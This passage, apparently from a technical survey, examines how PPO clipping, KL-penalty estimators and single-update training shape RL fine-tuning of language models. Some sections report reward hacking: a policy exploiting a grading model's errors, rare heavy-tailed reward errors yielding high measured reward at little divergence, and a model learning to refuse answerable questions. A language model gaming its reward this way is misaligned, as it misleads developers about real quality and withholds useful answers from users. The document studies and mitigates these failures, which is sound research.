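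When Schulman and colleagues proposed PPO in 2017, they claimed only that clipping "removes the incentive" for moving a ratio out of range. They illustrated this with the first update on Hopper, a one-legged robot, where the new policy had a KL divergence of about 0.02 from the old one. That is about the size of a TRPO step, which may have encouraged people to treat clipping as a trust region that needs less computation.

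### Why a zero gradient does not hold a ratio in place

A ratio that has lost its gradient can still change because other samples update the weights it depends on. Suppose two actions with positive advantages depend on one shared weight, and the first action's log-ratio responds ten times as strongly to it as the second's. The first ratio reaches 1.2 and loses its gradient. The second has barely changed, so its gradient continues to change the weight until its ratio also reaches 1.2. By then the first ratio is 1.2^10, or about 6.2, even though clipping has worked as designed on both samples.

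*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) proved more generally that a small enough step moves a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range whenever the gradient of the whole batch points in the direction the sample's own gradient would have taken without clipping. In about a million samples from the paper's benchmark tasks, this condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

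Momentum adds to the problem because many optimizers add a fraction of the previous step, often 0.9, to the next one. If every gradient became zero at once, an optimizer using 0.9 would still move the parameters by about nine times the length of its last step, and nothing in the clipped objective would reverse this movement.

Clipping also changes which samples contribute to later updates. Chen, Peng and Zhang (2018), in *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization*, noted that samples with large advantages produce the largest updates and their probability ratios tend to leave the clipping range first. After several epochs, less important states may have received more updates than important ones. The advantages also stay fixed, so the remaining updates don't shrink as the policy moves away from its data, when smaller updates would be most useful.

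### Truly PPO and the rollback

*Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* measured ratios on six robot tasks, with ten runs each. The largest ratio in a batch rose above 4 on every task, although the upper limit of the clip range was 1.2. On three of the tasks, more than 30% of ratios were outside the range at the end of an update.

The proposed remedy, called rollback, replaces the flat part of the objective with a slope back toward the range. For a positive advantage of 1 and a ratio r above 1 + ε, the objective becomes

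(1 + α)(1 + ε) − α × r

where α now sets the strength of the pull. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.3, the objective falls from 1.2 at the edge to 1.11 at a ratio of 1.5. Ordinary clipping would leave it at 1.2. Wang and colleagues proved that the best policy under this objective stays inside the range as α goes to infinity. At any practical α, the slope only competes with the push from other samples, and it can lose. In the runs it reduced both the share of ratios outside the range and their size.

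Even a perfect limit on sampled ratios would not limit KL divergence, because it would not apply to actions that the policy didn't sample. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the batch contains only the first. An update to 0.5, 0.4999 and 0.0001 leaves the sampled ratio at exactly 1, yet the KL divergence from old to new is about 1.8. With three or more actions, the divergence has no upper limit. For robots with continuous actions, narrowing the policy's distribution and shifting its center can have the same effect. These are worst cases, and training may rarely approach them.

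The full method, Truly PPO, therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence when the divergence at a state exceeds a threshold and the ratio has moved in the direction its advantage favors. On Hopper, it reached a target score after 166,000 time steps, compared with 267,000 for PPO, and its average reward late in training was 15% higher. That reward was 25% higher on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, and 6% lower on Swimmer, an easier task. PPO ran at its recommended clip range, while Truly PPO used coefficients chosen for these tasks, so tuning may explain part of the gain.

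The method with the smallest KL divergence did not always get the highest reward. A version with the KL trigger but no rollback had slightly smaller maximum divergences than Truly PPO on some tasks, but it received lower reward on five of the six tasks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (Zhu and Rosendo, 2020) later replaced the flat clip with another sloped function and reported better performance and stability than both PPO and rollback.

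### What the Humanoid measurements showed

In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO on Humanoid-v2, a simulated walking figure. They also tested PPO-M, a minimal version that keeps clipping but omits the extra features of standard PPO code. Every 25 updates, they recorded the largest ratio and the average KL divergence between successive policies, on the training samples and on fresh ones.

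The largest ratios repeatedly exceeded 1.2 under both versions of PPO, but the average KL divergence stayed small compared with TRPO's limit of 0.07. The results on fresh samples were similar.

These results are compatible because one extreme ratio can set the maximum while barely changing the average. The KL divergence from the old policy to the new one equals the average of (r − 1) − log r over the old policy's actions. If one ratio in a batch of 2,048 samples is 4 and the others are split evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, the largest ratio is far outside the clip range, but the estimated divergence is about 0.006. The extreme sample contributes less than 0.001 of that.

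Clipping does not explain why most ratios stayed close to 1. The first optimizer step on each batch is unclipped, as Engstrom and colleagues stress, so its size depends on the learning rate and the slope of the objective. They also measured agents they had already tuned for high reward, which favors step sizes that work. Standard PPO's extra features mattered too, because PPO-M used the same clipping rule but its KL divergence rose during training, while standard PPO's peaked about halfway and then fell. One of those features, a learning rate that decreases over the run, would produce such a fall.

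The standard code contained nine features that the original paper barely described or left out. They include scaling and clipping the rewards, normalizing the observations, limiting the size of the gradient, and choosing the initial weights in a particular way. Engstrom and colleagues trained at least 80 agents for each combination of method and task, with these average rewards:

| Method | Limit on updates | Extra features | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
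|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | clipping | standard | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO-M | clipping | none | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | none | tuned | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | average KL | none | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO+ | average KL | tuned | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

Adding the features raised TRPO's score on Humanoid from 586 to 1,030, well above PPO's. On every task, the largest gain from adding features exceeded the largest difference between PPO and TRPO with similar features. PPO's apparent advantage over TRPO therefore comes more from the features than from clipping.

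PPO without clipping matched standard PPO on Humanoid and came close on Hopper, but was clearly worse on Walker2d. According to the paper's appendix, the version without clipping used policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower, so the close results don't show that clipping does little. Updates still had to be kept small, and the lower learning rates chosen in the hyperparameter search did this in place of clipping.

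This also helps explain an apparent conflict with the Truly PPO experiments, in which PPO failed on every task when the researchers removed clipping or widened the range to 0.4–1.6. Those experiments tested the effect of removing the limit, while Engstrom and colleagues tested whether other settings could replace it.

### Ten epochs against one

In *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient*, Wang, Zhang and Gao (2025) repeated the ratio measurement on Hopper with different numbers of epochs per batch. PPO consistently broke its ratio bound with the usual ten epochs. With one epoch it stayed within the bound but earned less reward.

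Wang and colleagues argue that the score was lower because the value function was poorly trained. PPO trains its policy and its value function in the same loop, so cutting ten epochs to one also gives the value function a tenth of its usual training, which makes its advantage estimates worse. If they are right, the lower score does not show that breaking the bound is harmless or useful.

A test of this idea used a plain policy gradient, with one policy step per batch and no clipping, and increased only the value function's training. With 50 or more value steps per batch, it roughly matched PPO on three robot tasks and beat it on two harder ones, Ant and Humanoid. PPO also did much better on those two with two epochs and larger minibatches, which cut the policy updates per batch from 320 to 8. In these tasks, many policy steps on one batch seem to have been a side effect of training the value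 function properly, and clipping limited the harm they did. The experiments cover only continuous control, and the explanation doesn't directly apply to GRPO, which has no value function to train.

### A failed constraint or a useful heuristic

Clipping routinely fails to keep ratios inside the clipping range, so a maximum ratio of 4 in a PPO run is weak evidence that anything unusual has gone wrong.

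A more favorable reading is that PPO didn't need to bound the ratio. TRPO didn't control the KL divergence at the worst state either, the available guarantee for practical limits concerns average KL, and the tuned PPO agents kept that average small. Clipping would then be a heuristic that indirectly helps control average KL, the quantity the guarantee covers.

A result from Colletti and Holzinger complicates this reading. They compared clipping with a penalty on the average KL divergence, adjusting the penalty's strength after each batch to target a divergence of 0.02. If only the average mattered, the penalty should have done about as well as clipping. It did on the easier tasks, but it scored 159 on Ant, where clipping scored 2,193, and 553 on Humanoid, where clipping scored 660. They argue that a single coefficient strong enough to restrain a few runaway samples also holds back all the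 others, while clipping acts on each sample separately. They chose the penalty's settings on easier tasks, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

The evidence seems to favor the heuristic view. At a given learning rate, clipping does restrain the policy, since loosening it made both the ratios and the KL divergences much larger in the Truly PPO experiments. But the average policy change stays small only if the learning rate and the number of steps suit the task. The value of ε is therefore a poor guide to how far the policy moved, so that distance has to be measured.

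### Stopping when measured KL is too high

The simplest response to a missing constraint is to measure KL divergence during the epochs and stop using the batch once the divergence passes a threshold. The PPO code in Spinning Up, which OpenAI released in 2018 for teaching, keeps the clip but ends the policy updates for a batch when the estimated KL divergence exceeds 1.5 times a target (0.01 by default). ESPO, a later method that Colletti and Holzinger describe, removes ratio clipping and relies on early stopping.

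Early stopping ends all policy updates on the current batch, so other samples and momentum can't push a ratio further out, as they can when clipping zeroes the gradient for one sample. It is still weaker than TRPO's line search because the check comes after the step that exceeds the threshold, and that step is usually kept. A single very large step can therefore go far past the threshold. The adaptive KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested alongside clipping reacts even later. Its coefficient doubles when the divergence after an update is more than 1.5 times the target, but the new coefficient applies only to the next batch.

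The KL estimate can also mislead. A common version averages −log r over the sampled actions and can be negative, even though KL divergence cannot. Suppose an update changes the probabilities of two actions from 0.5 each to 0.6 and 0.4, and a batch of ten contains the first action six times. The estimate is −0.02, while the true value is +0.02. Averaging (r − 1) − log r instead gives 0.02 for the same batch. Either version can miss a large change at a few states or in actions that the batch doesn't contain.

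A stopping rule should apply only to the policy. If it also stops training the value function, it could bring back the weakness that Wang, Zhang and Gao found in the one-epoch runs.

### When the network's representations collapse

Shared weights carry clipped ratios outward, and this problem gets worse when a network loses its ability to tell states apart. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained PPO on six Atari games and four robot tasks and measured the rank of the last hidden layer's activations, which is roughly the number of independent directions needed to capture 99% of their variation across states.

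The rank declined in five of the six games and in seven of eight robot configurations. In three games and three robot tasks, the policy's performance also collapsed. More epochs per batch sped up the decline. In the worst cases, nearly all the neurons in the layer were inactive, and the policy produced the same almost uniform distribution over actions in every state. Its average entropy, a common measure of how varied a policy's choices are, was high, so someone watching only entropy could have mistaken the collapse for healthy exploration.

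Clipping should have slowed such a rapid change, but Moalla and colleagues found that it became unreliable as the rank fell. The argument in Truly PPO may explain why. If two states produce almost the same activity in the last layer, any change to the output weights moves both policies together. Clipping a sample from one state then has little effect, because an unclipped sample from the other still changes the first state's probabilities. In the extreme case where the last layer represents all states alike, clipping can no longer limit the policy change in any state separately.

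Poor representations and a weak trust region made each other worse in these runs. Moalla and colleagues tested this link by penalizing changes in the last layer's inputs. This and other measures to stabilize the representations improved the trust region and reduced the collapses, which is better evidence of causation than a correlation alone. Without such measures, collapsed networks were hard to recover because they had also lost much of their ability to learn new outputs. The networks were small and lacked the normalization layers that language models normally include, so the same collapse may be less common in language models.

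## 2019 to 2026: KL penalties that do not keep the model near its reference

Clipping and early stopping act on individual updates. The KL penalty toward the reference model is meant to limit the total drift instead. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues used one in 2019 when they fine-tuned language models on human preferences. With this penalty, the training objective is

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference)

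where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL(policy, reference) is averaged over responses that the policy writes. A reward model usually learns from responses that the starting model wrote, so it is most likely to be accurate near that model. Fakoor and colleagues mention a second purpose, which is to keep the policy from forgetting its general language abilities.

Many training programs compute a gradient for the KL penalty that does not match the penalty's formula. Even a correct gradient may be too weak to keep the model near its reference, or may come from an average that the harmful change barely affects.

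### In the reward or in the loss

Nobody can compute the exact KL divergence over all possible responses because there are too many of them. Programs estimate it from the sampled tokens, using each token's probability under the policy (p) and under the reference model (q). Training can use this estimate in two places.

PPO systems that train on human preferences subtract β times the KL estimate from the reward and treat the result as a constant during differentiation. Tokens with a large estimate then become less probable, just as they would after a low reward. GRPO popularized the alternative of adding β times the estimate to the loss and differentiating the estimate directly.

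These are not equivalent. A change in the weights affects an average over samples in two ways, because it changes the estimate for each token and also changes how often the policy produces that token. If s is the gradient of log p, the direction that makes the token more probable, then the full gradient is

average of (gradient of the estimate) + average of (estimate × s)

A penalty in the loss supplies only the first term, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed, while a penalty in the reward supplies only the second. Whether the missing term matters depends on the estimator.

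### Three estimators and their gradients

John Schulman described three estimators in a blog post that practitioners still follow:

k1 = log(p / q)

k2 = ½ × (log(p / q))²

k3 = q / p − 1 + log(p / q)

The average of k1 over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence by definition. k3 adds q/p − 1, which averages zero over the same samples, so its average is also correct. k3 is never negative and usually varies less than k1. The average of k2 is slightly wrong, but it is close to the KL divergence when the two models are similar.

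Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what happens when a program differentiates each estimator as a loss. Since q is constant, the gradients for one token are

k1: s

k2: log(p / q) × s

k3: (1 − q / p) × s

The average of s over the policy's samples is the sum over tokens of p times s. Because s is the gradient of p, divided by p, the p cancels and leaves the sum of the gradients of all the probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero. The k1 loss therefore has no effect on average and only adds noise.

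For k2, the average is the sum of p × log(p/q) × s. Differentiating the definition of KL(policy, reference) gives the same sum plus a term that is zero for the reason just given, so k2 has the correct gradient even though its value is slightly wrong. *KDRL* (2025), which combines reinforcement learning with imitation of a stronger model, reports the same result for k2 and also reports that k3 has the right value but the wrong gradient.

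For k3, the 1 drops out and leaves minus the sum of q × s, which is the gradient of KL(reference, policy), the divergence in the other direction. The two divergences respond very differently to large gaps. The table gives the multiplier on s for a single sampled token. A positive multiplier pushes the token's probability down.

| Policy's probability / reference's | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
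| 0.001 | 1 | −6.9 | −999 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.69 | −1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.999 |

If the policy makes a token 1,000 times as likely as the reference does, the factor is 6.9 under k2 and 0.999 under k3. At a million times, the k2 factor rises to 13.8, while the k3 factor stays just below 1. If the token has an advantage of 1.5 and β is 0.3, its own k2 penalty balances the advantage once the ratio reaches e^5, or about 148, whereas its k3 penalty never cancels more than 0.3 of the advantage.

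The training log would not show the difference. For the token at a ratio of 1,000, k3 is 5.9, a large value that would raise the logged average, even though the push is less than 1. Tang and Munos generalize the point by multiplying the q/p − 1 part of k3 by an arbitrary number λ. The estimate has the correct average for every λ, but the strength of the penalty is proportional to λ and vanishes at λ = 0. The logged KL can therefore be accurate even when the penalty does not restrain the model at all.

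### What the wrong gradients do in training

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a toy problem with 100 possible outcomes, where they could compute the exact answer. When the policy started far from the reference, the k1 loss let the divergence grow, probably because its noise moved the parameters at random. The k3 loss reduced the divergence, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, k3 led to the best policy for the reversed penalty rather than the intended one.

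With language models, how well k3 worked depended on how far the policy was from its reference. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on mathematics reached similar rewards at similar KL divergences under k3 and the correct gradient, as the rows near 1 in the table would suggest. The k1 loss led to the most divergence for a given reward. Tang and Munos then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the policy began far from its reference. The correct gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while k3 reduced it only a little.

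Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared k1 and k3 in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with checkable answers, drawing new samples for each update and trying β values from 0.05 to 1.

| Estimator and place | What the penalty reduces, for one token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | KL(policy, reference) | stable, highest scores |
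| k1 in the loss | nothing | unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | KL(policy, reference) − KL(reference, policy) | partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 in the loss | KL(reference, policy) | stable, lower scores |

The third row follows from the formula for the full gradient. The gradients from placing k3 in the reward and in the loss must add up to the correct gradient, so the reward placement gives the correct gradient minus the loss placement's gradient. The resulting penalty includes a subtracted divergence, which almost cancels the rest of the penalty near the reference. Further away, the policy can lower its penalty by suppressing tokens that the reference favors, the opposite of what a developer would want.

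Shah and colleagues found that, at β = 0.05, models scored higher with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. For Qwen, the average relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. For Llama, they were 16% and 4%. These results support using the correct gradient when a penalty is used. They do not show that a stronger penalty helps, since scores fell as β rose.

Part of k1's advantage may come from how it handles whole responses. Each token affects which tokens follow it, and so how far the policy later diverges from the reference. A penalty in the reward can reflect this effect, but a loss that treats each token separately leaves it out, even with k2. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, gradients that covered the whole response reduced the divergence faster than the best token-by-token version.

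### Samples from an older policy

The derivations so far assume that the current policy generated the samples. This assumption fails if the program takes several steps on one batch or the inference engine runs on older weights. The term q/p − 1 then no longer averages zero, and even the logged value of k3 can be wrong.

Suppose the old policy and the reference both give two tokens a probability of 0.5, and the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true KL(policy, reference) is 0.37, but averaged over the old policy's samples, k3 is 1.27 and k1 is −0.51. If the current probabilities are only 0.55 and 0.45, k3 is 0.0051 and the true value is 0.0050. Fakoor and colleagues, who use k3 to measure distance from the rollout policy itself, note that it matches the true divergence only to second order in the ratio's distance from 1. It is therefore accurate enough only for small changes.

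*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) concludes that all these estimators also have biased gradients on older samples, though the bias is generally smallest for k2. The k1 loss gets worse on these samples because the average of s is no longer zero. Minimizing the loss then lowers the probability of tokens the old policy favored, regardless of their probability under the reference model. This may explain a result in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trained language models that fill in many tokens at once. With k1 as a loss, the policy learned for a while and then collapsed, as its KL estimate fell far below zero and its gradients grew uncontrollably. Training with k2 remained stable. Chance can make k1 slightly negative in one batch, but a large, persistent negative value means something is wrong.

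Zhang, Liu and colleagues pointed out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) that GRPO's penalty omits the importance weight that would correct for older samples. Their correction multiplies k3 by the importance ratio r. DeepSeek adopted the same formula for a large production model, described in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025).

The correction repairs two faults at once, provided the program differentiates r as well. The gradient of r × k3 is

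r × (k3 + 1 − q / p) × s = r × log(p / q) × s

The terms in q/p cancel, leaving k2's correct gradient with a weight for the older samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) uses the same method on fresh samples. There r equals 1, so the logged value doesn't change, but the gradient of r still supplies the missing term.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* gives a practical reason for the change. When a token is far less probable under the policy than under the reference, the ordinary k3 loss gives it a very large weight, such as the −999 in the table. Such tokens are rarely sampled, so the penalty causes occasional very large updates, to which the report attributes unstable training. The correction is exact only for individual tokens. Shah and colleagues explain that an exact correction for whole responses would need the product of all the token ratios, which varies too much to be useful for long responses.

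### Correct gradients that pull too weakly

The objective has an exact solution, which shows how much restraint to expect from a given β. The best policy is

policy(y) proportional to reference(y) × exp(reward(y) / β)

for each response y. Suppose a faulty reward gives 1 to a meaningless phrase and 0 to everything else, and the reference writes the phrase once in a million responses. With β = 0.1, the best policy writes it about 2% of the time. With β = 0.04, the best policy writes almost nothing else.

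Only the ratio of reward to β matters, so multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. A coefficient copied from another project may therefore be far too small. GRPO also divides rewards by each group's standard deviation, which makes the penalty weaker on prompts where the rewards differ least. At GRPO's original coefficient of 0.04, even k2's correct gradient would balance an advantage of 1.5 on a token only when the policy made that token about 2 × 10^16 times as likely as the reference did.

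A weak penalty can also act too late. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) constructed a one-prompt problem in which the starting model gives the best response a probability of at least 1/6. They proved that ordinary policy-gradient training can make this response exponentially unlikely while the average reward keeps rising, after which learning stalls for an exponentially long time. This happens even with exact gradients and a KL penalty. The policy needs a small β to end up near the maximum reward, but the penalty then has a noticeable effect only after the best response has almost disappeared. The proof covers a worst case, although Huang and colleagues expect similar problems in practice.

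The KL penalty's pull toward the reference can even weaken as the model drifts. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a scoring rule meant to discourage made-up answers. It gives +1 for a correct answer, a deduction for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Suppose a model answers 88% of questions, gets 55% of those right and loses 4.5 points for each mistake. Its average score is −1.30. Declining every question scores 0, with a KL divergence of only log(1/0.12), or 2.12. Complete refusal therefore beats the starting model unless the penalty coefficient β is above about 0.61, and the paper gives its typical range as 0.001 to 0.05.

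A model that refuses everything could still score more by answering the questions it is sure of, but the penalty does little to move it back toward answering. The penalty's pull on the log-odds of answering is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of answering. As P falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the KL divergence rises from 0.43 to 2.11, but the pull (before multiplying by β) falls from 0.50 to 0.009. The reward gradient is also proportional to P × (1 − P), so it doesn't bring the model back either. Meanwhile, the average reward rises toward zero, which looks like progress.

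In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, this rule took no more than ten optimizer steps to silence questions the model could still solve. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed but eventually recovered. The theory assumes a simpler structure than ordinary language models have, so these runs are better evidence that the problem is real.

Che and colleagues note that KL(reference, policy) would resist this collapse, because its value grows without limit as P approaches zero. The k3 loss has the same gradient on average, so the "wrong" direction would seem safer in this case. But nearly all of that gradient comes from the rare samples in which the model does answer, so a batch containing only refusals would provide almost none.

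### Rare changes and heavy-tailed errors

The objective penalizes the average KL divergence across prompts, so a policy can change completely on a few prompts with little penalty. If a policy is unchanged on 990 of 1,000 prompts and has a KL divergence of 20 on the other ten, the average is 0.2. A mild shift of 0.2 on every prompt gives the same average. The largest values for individual prompts would distinguish the two cases.

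In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how much reward a policy can gain through rare changes of this kind. They split the measured reward into true quality plus an error, and proved that the possible gain depends on how common extreme errors are. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of very large values falls slowly as the values grow, some policies can reach any average reward with a KL divergence as close to zero as desired. These policies may have no higher true quality than the starting model.

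Suppose a response from the reference model has a 1/t² chance of earning a reward above t. A reward above 10,000 then occurs once in 100 million responses. A policy that produces such responses 0.1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the reference of only about 0.01. Aiming for even rarer responses with higher rewards can achieve the same gain with less divergence. If the chance were e^(−t) instead, producing rewards above 10,000 0.1% of the time would require a divergence of about 10.

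This result shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, but the scores mostly looked light-tailed. When they searched for token sequences that the larger model would score highly, the best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by about 0.02 points. The extreme case cannot occur when the reward has an upper limit, as with a check for a correct answer.

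They also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, the best policy's true quality rises without limit as β decreases, if quality itself has no ceiling. But they doubt that real errors are independent of quality, since the same features of a response can affect both. They conclude that KL penalties alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models works as well as it does.

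### When a penalty helps

The best recent evidence in favor of KL penalties concerns stability. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on an arithmetic puzzle with samples from policies up to 5, 10 or 20 versions old. Training became unstable without a penalty, but with β = 0.005, either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss kept it stable. Both penalties also worked for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. None of the gradients is exactly right on such old samples, so a penalty can be useful without an exact gradient. But the rewards came from checking answers, which leaves little room for over-optimization, so these runs show that the penalties protect against stale data rather than over-optimization.

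Evidence that penalties prevent over-optimization is weaker. In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026), a Llama3-8B model trained on a reward model scored 21.8 on the Arena-Hard chat benchmark with the default penalty and 22.1 without it. On IFEval, which tests precise instruction-following, the score fell from 59.6 before training to 47.0 with the penalty and 44.1 without. The penalty may have preserved a little of this ability, but replacing clipping with a smooth penalty on each update preserved far more, keeping the score at 55.6. The comparison covers only one nonzero value of β, so a larger value might have done better.

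Developers have responded by treating the penalty as optional. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that the best strength varies by subject and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. This makes sense where a program can check the answer, because the penalty's main drawback there is slower learning. Dropping the penalty is riskier when a reward model or another language model is the judge. Keeping a small one may not be enough either, as the legal-questions run described earlier shows.

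*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests a safeguard that penalizes the size of the reward gradient instead of the distance from the reference. The idea is that exploitable mistakes in a reward often form narrow peaks, where a small change in the response changes the score a lot. In one experiment, a small Qwen model trained on grade-school mathematics, with its answers scored by a slightly larger judge that had access to the correct ones. Without the safeguard, the policy learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its true accuracy collapsed as the gradient grew. The gradient penalty prevented this, and it also beat a KL penalty on human-preference and rule-based tasks. The gradient penalty does not protect against a reward that is wrong over a broad, flat region.

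Ackermann and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both found that the KL penalty works better when training periodically resets the reference to the current policy, as in iterative GRPO. Each stage can then use a large β without holding the model near its starting point for the whole run. Huang and colleagues proved that resets avoid the collapse in their theory, and Ackermann and colleagues found that, in a summarization task, resets led to regions where the reward model was more accurate. But each reset also sets the logged divergence back to zero, and the penalty limits drift only within each stage. To know how far the model has moved overall, a developer has to keep the original reference and measure against it separately.

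## 2025 onward: clipping goes unused with one update per batch

When the KL penalty is weak or absent, clipping is the main safeguard on how fast a language model changes. But if the trainer takes only one optimizer step on each batch, clipping has no effect at any point in the run.

### Why every ratio is exactly 1

With one update per batch, training repeats these steps:

1. The current model writes a batch of responses.
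2. The trainer computes each token's probability and stores it as the old probability.
3. The trainer computes the loss, dividing each current probability by the old one. The weights have not changed, so every ratio is 1.
4. The optimizer changes the weights.
5. The trainer discards the batch, and the changed model becomes the next old policy.

The ratio still has a gradient, because the trainer treats the old probability as a constant. At a ratio of 1, each token contributes A × s, where A is its advantage and s is the gradient of its log-probability. This is the plain policy gradient. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) derives it by deleting the minimum and the clip from GRPO's objective. A clip range of 0.999 to 1.001 therefore gives the same update as one of 0.8 to 1.2.

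The optimizer's step can be any size, because nothing compares the policies before and after it. If every step made a token 1.5 times as likely, five steps would raise its probability from 0.1 to 0.76, while the logged ratios stayed at exactly 1 and the clip fraction at zero.

Ratios move away from 1 only after an optimizer step, so they all stay at 1 when a trainer splits a batch to fit it into memory and then adds up the gradients for a single step. Taking more steps makes clipping possible, but clipping can't respond to the change made by the last step on a batch, because no ratios are computed after that step. With two steps on separate halves of a batch, the first half always has ratios of 1, and the ratios in the second half reflect only the first step.

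This assumes that the same weights and the same computation produce both probabilities. If the old probabilities come from the inference engine, numerical differences can move the ratios away from 1.

### One update against two

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested training without a working clip. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 46 from 3, 7 and 25. They used GRPO with 128 puzzles per batch, eight responses per puzzle and no KL penalty. One run took two optimizer steps per batch, on 64 puzzles each, and the other took one step on all 128.

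The run with two updates per batch remained stable, while the run with one improved at first but collapsed within 800 steps, and its policy drifted far from the starting model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with one update per batch also got sharply worse late in training. On Countdown, GRPO was stable for 400 steps with eight updates per batch and for 800 steps with 16, although the final reward was lower with 16 (0.66 compared with 0.72).

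Stale data alone would cause the opposite pattern, so the lack of clipping is a plausible explanation. But the comparison also changed the number of puzzles per step. Averaging over more puzzles makes the gradient less noisy, which usually helps. However, these runs used the AdamW optimizer, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. With less noise, more of each step goes in a consistent direction, so the policy may move further per step.

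### Removing clipping and ratio weighting separately

A second experiment changed only one thing at a time. In the clipped objective, each token's gradient is

(1 if kept, 0 if clipped) × A × r × s

In runs with two updates per batch, Zhang and colleagues found that replacing the ratio r with 1 while keeping the clip made little difference over 300 steps. Removing the clip while keeping r made training much less stable. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found the same pattern on grade-school mathematics with a smaller Qwen model and older samples. Scores were nearly identical with and without ratio weighting, but the plain policy gradient collapsed without clipping.

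Fresh samples seem to delay collapse. Zhang and colleagues' two runs with two updates per batch, and without ratios or clipping, both collapsed after about 120 to 180 steps, much sooner than the run with one update. Stale data may have sped up the collapse, but those runs also took twice as many optimizer steps per batch.

Removing the clip is not always harmful. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, reached a reward of 0.73 without clipping and 0.74 with it after 300 steps on Countdown. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small difference to Dr. GRPO's smaller updates. If one of eight answers is correct, its advantage is about 2.5 with division by the standard deviation and 0.875 without it.

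Overall gradient size is probably not the full explanation, because AdamW largely cancels any constant factor in the gradient. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also changes how much each group counts. It multiplies advantages by 2.8 when one of eight answers is correct and by 1.9 when four are, which raises the weight of lopsided groups relative to evenly split ones by a factor of about 1.5. Dr. GRPO may be more stable because it avoids this. The test was short, and it doesn't show whether Dr. GRPO would stay stable for 800 steps with one update per batch.

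### A weak penalty and a likelihood gate

Zhang and colleagues also added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to the run with one update per batch, but the reward still crashed to zero around step 900. This result shows little about stronger penalties, because the coefficient is 40 times smaller than GRPO's original one, which was already too small to offset a typical advantage in practice. A sufficiently strong KL penalty did stabilize training with two updates per batch and no ratios or clipping.

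Their proposed replacement for clipping, Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO), needs only the current policy. It averages the log-probabilities of a response's tokens and leaves the response out of the update if the average is above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. The motivation is a theorem about small changes. Changing one outcome's probability from p to p + δ produces a KL divergence of at least about

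δ² / (2p(1 − p))

A change of 0.005 therefore costs 0.00005 at p = 0.5 but 0.0013 at p = 0.99.

The theorem does not show that training changes confident tokens this much. A network computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities. A small push on one score changes that token's probability by about p(1 − p) times the push. Substituting this for δ gives a KL divergence proportional to p(1 − p), which is smallest for confident tokens. Zhang and colleagues answer that the optimizer enlarges small gradients. But the optimizer rescales each weight's gradient after it has been combined across the batch, so a confident token's share of that gradient stays small.

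The experiments are better evidence for the gate. With one update per batch, LGPO stayed stable for the full 800 steps. Dropping the same share of responses at random made training collapse within 100 steps, so the gate does more than reduce the amount of data. Training also collapsed when the gate was applied only to responses with positive advantages, or was applied only some of the time.

On Countdown, the gate removed 24.7% of training tokens. About half of these had zero advantage, so they would have contributed no gradient. Most of the rest came from failed responses, so the gate mainly kept training from penalizing confident tokens in wrong answers. This suggests the collapse may depend on which tokens the updates change, as well as the size of the updates.

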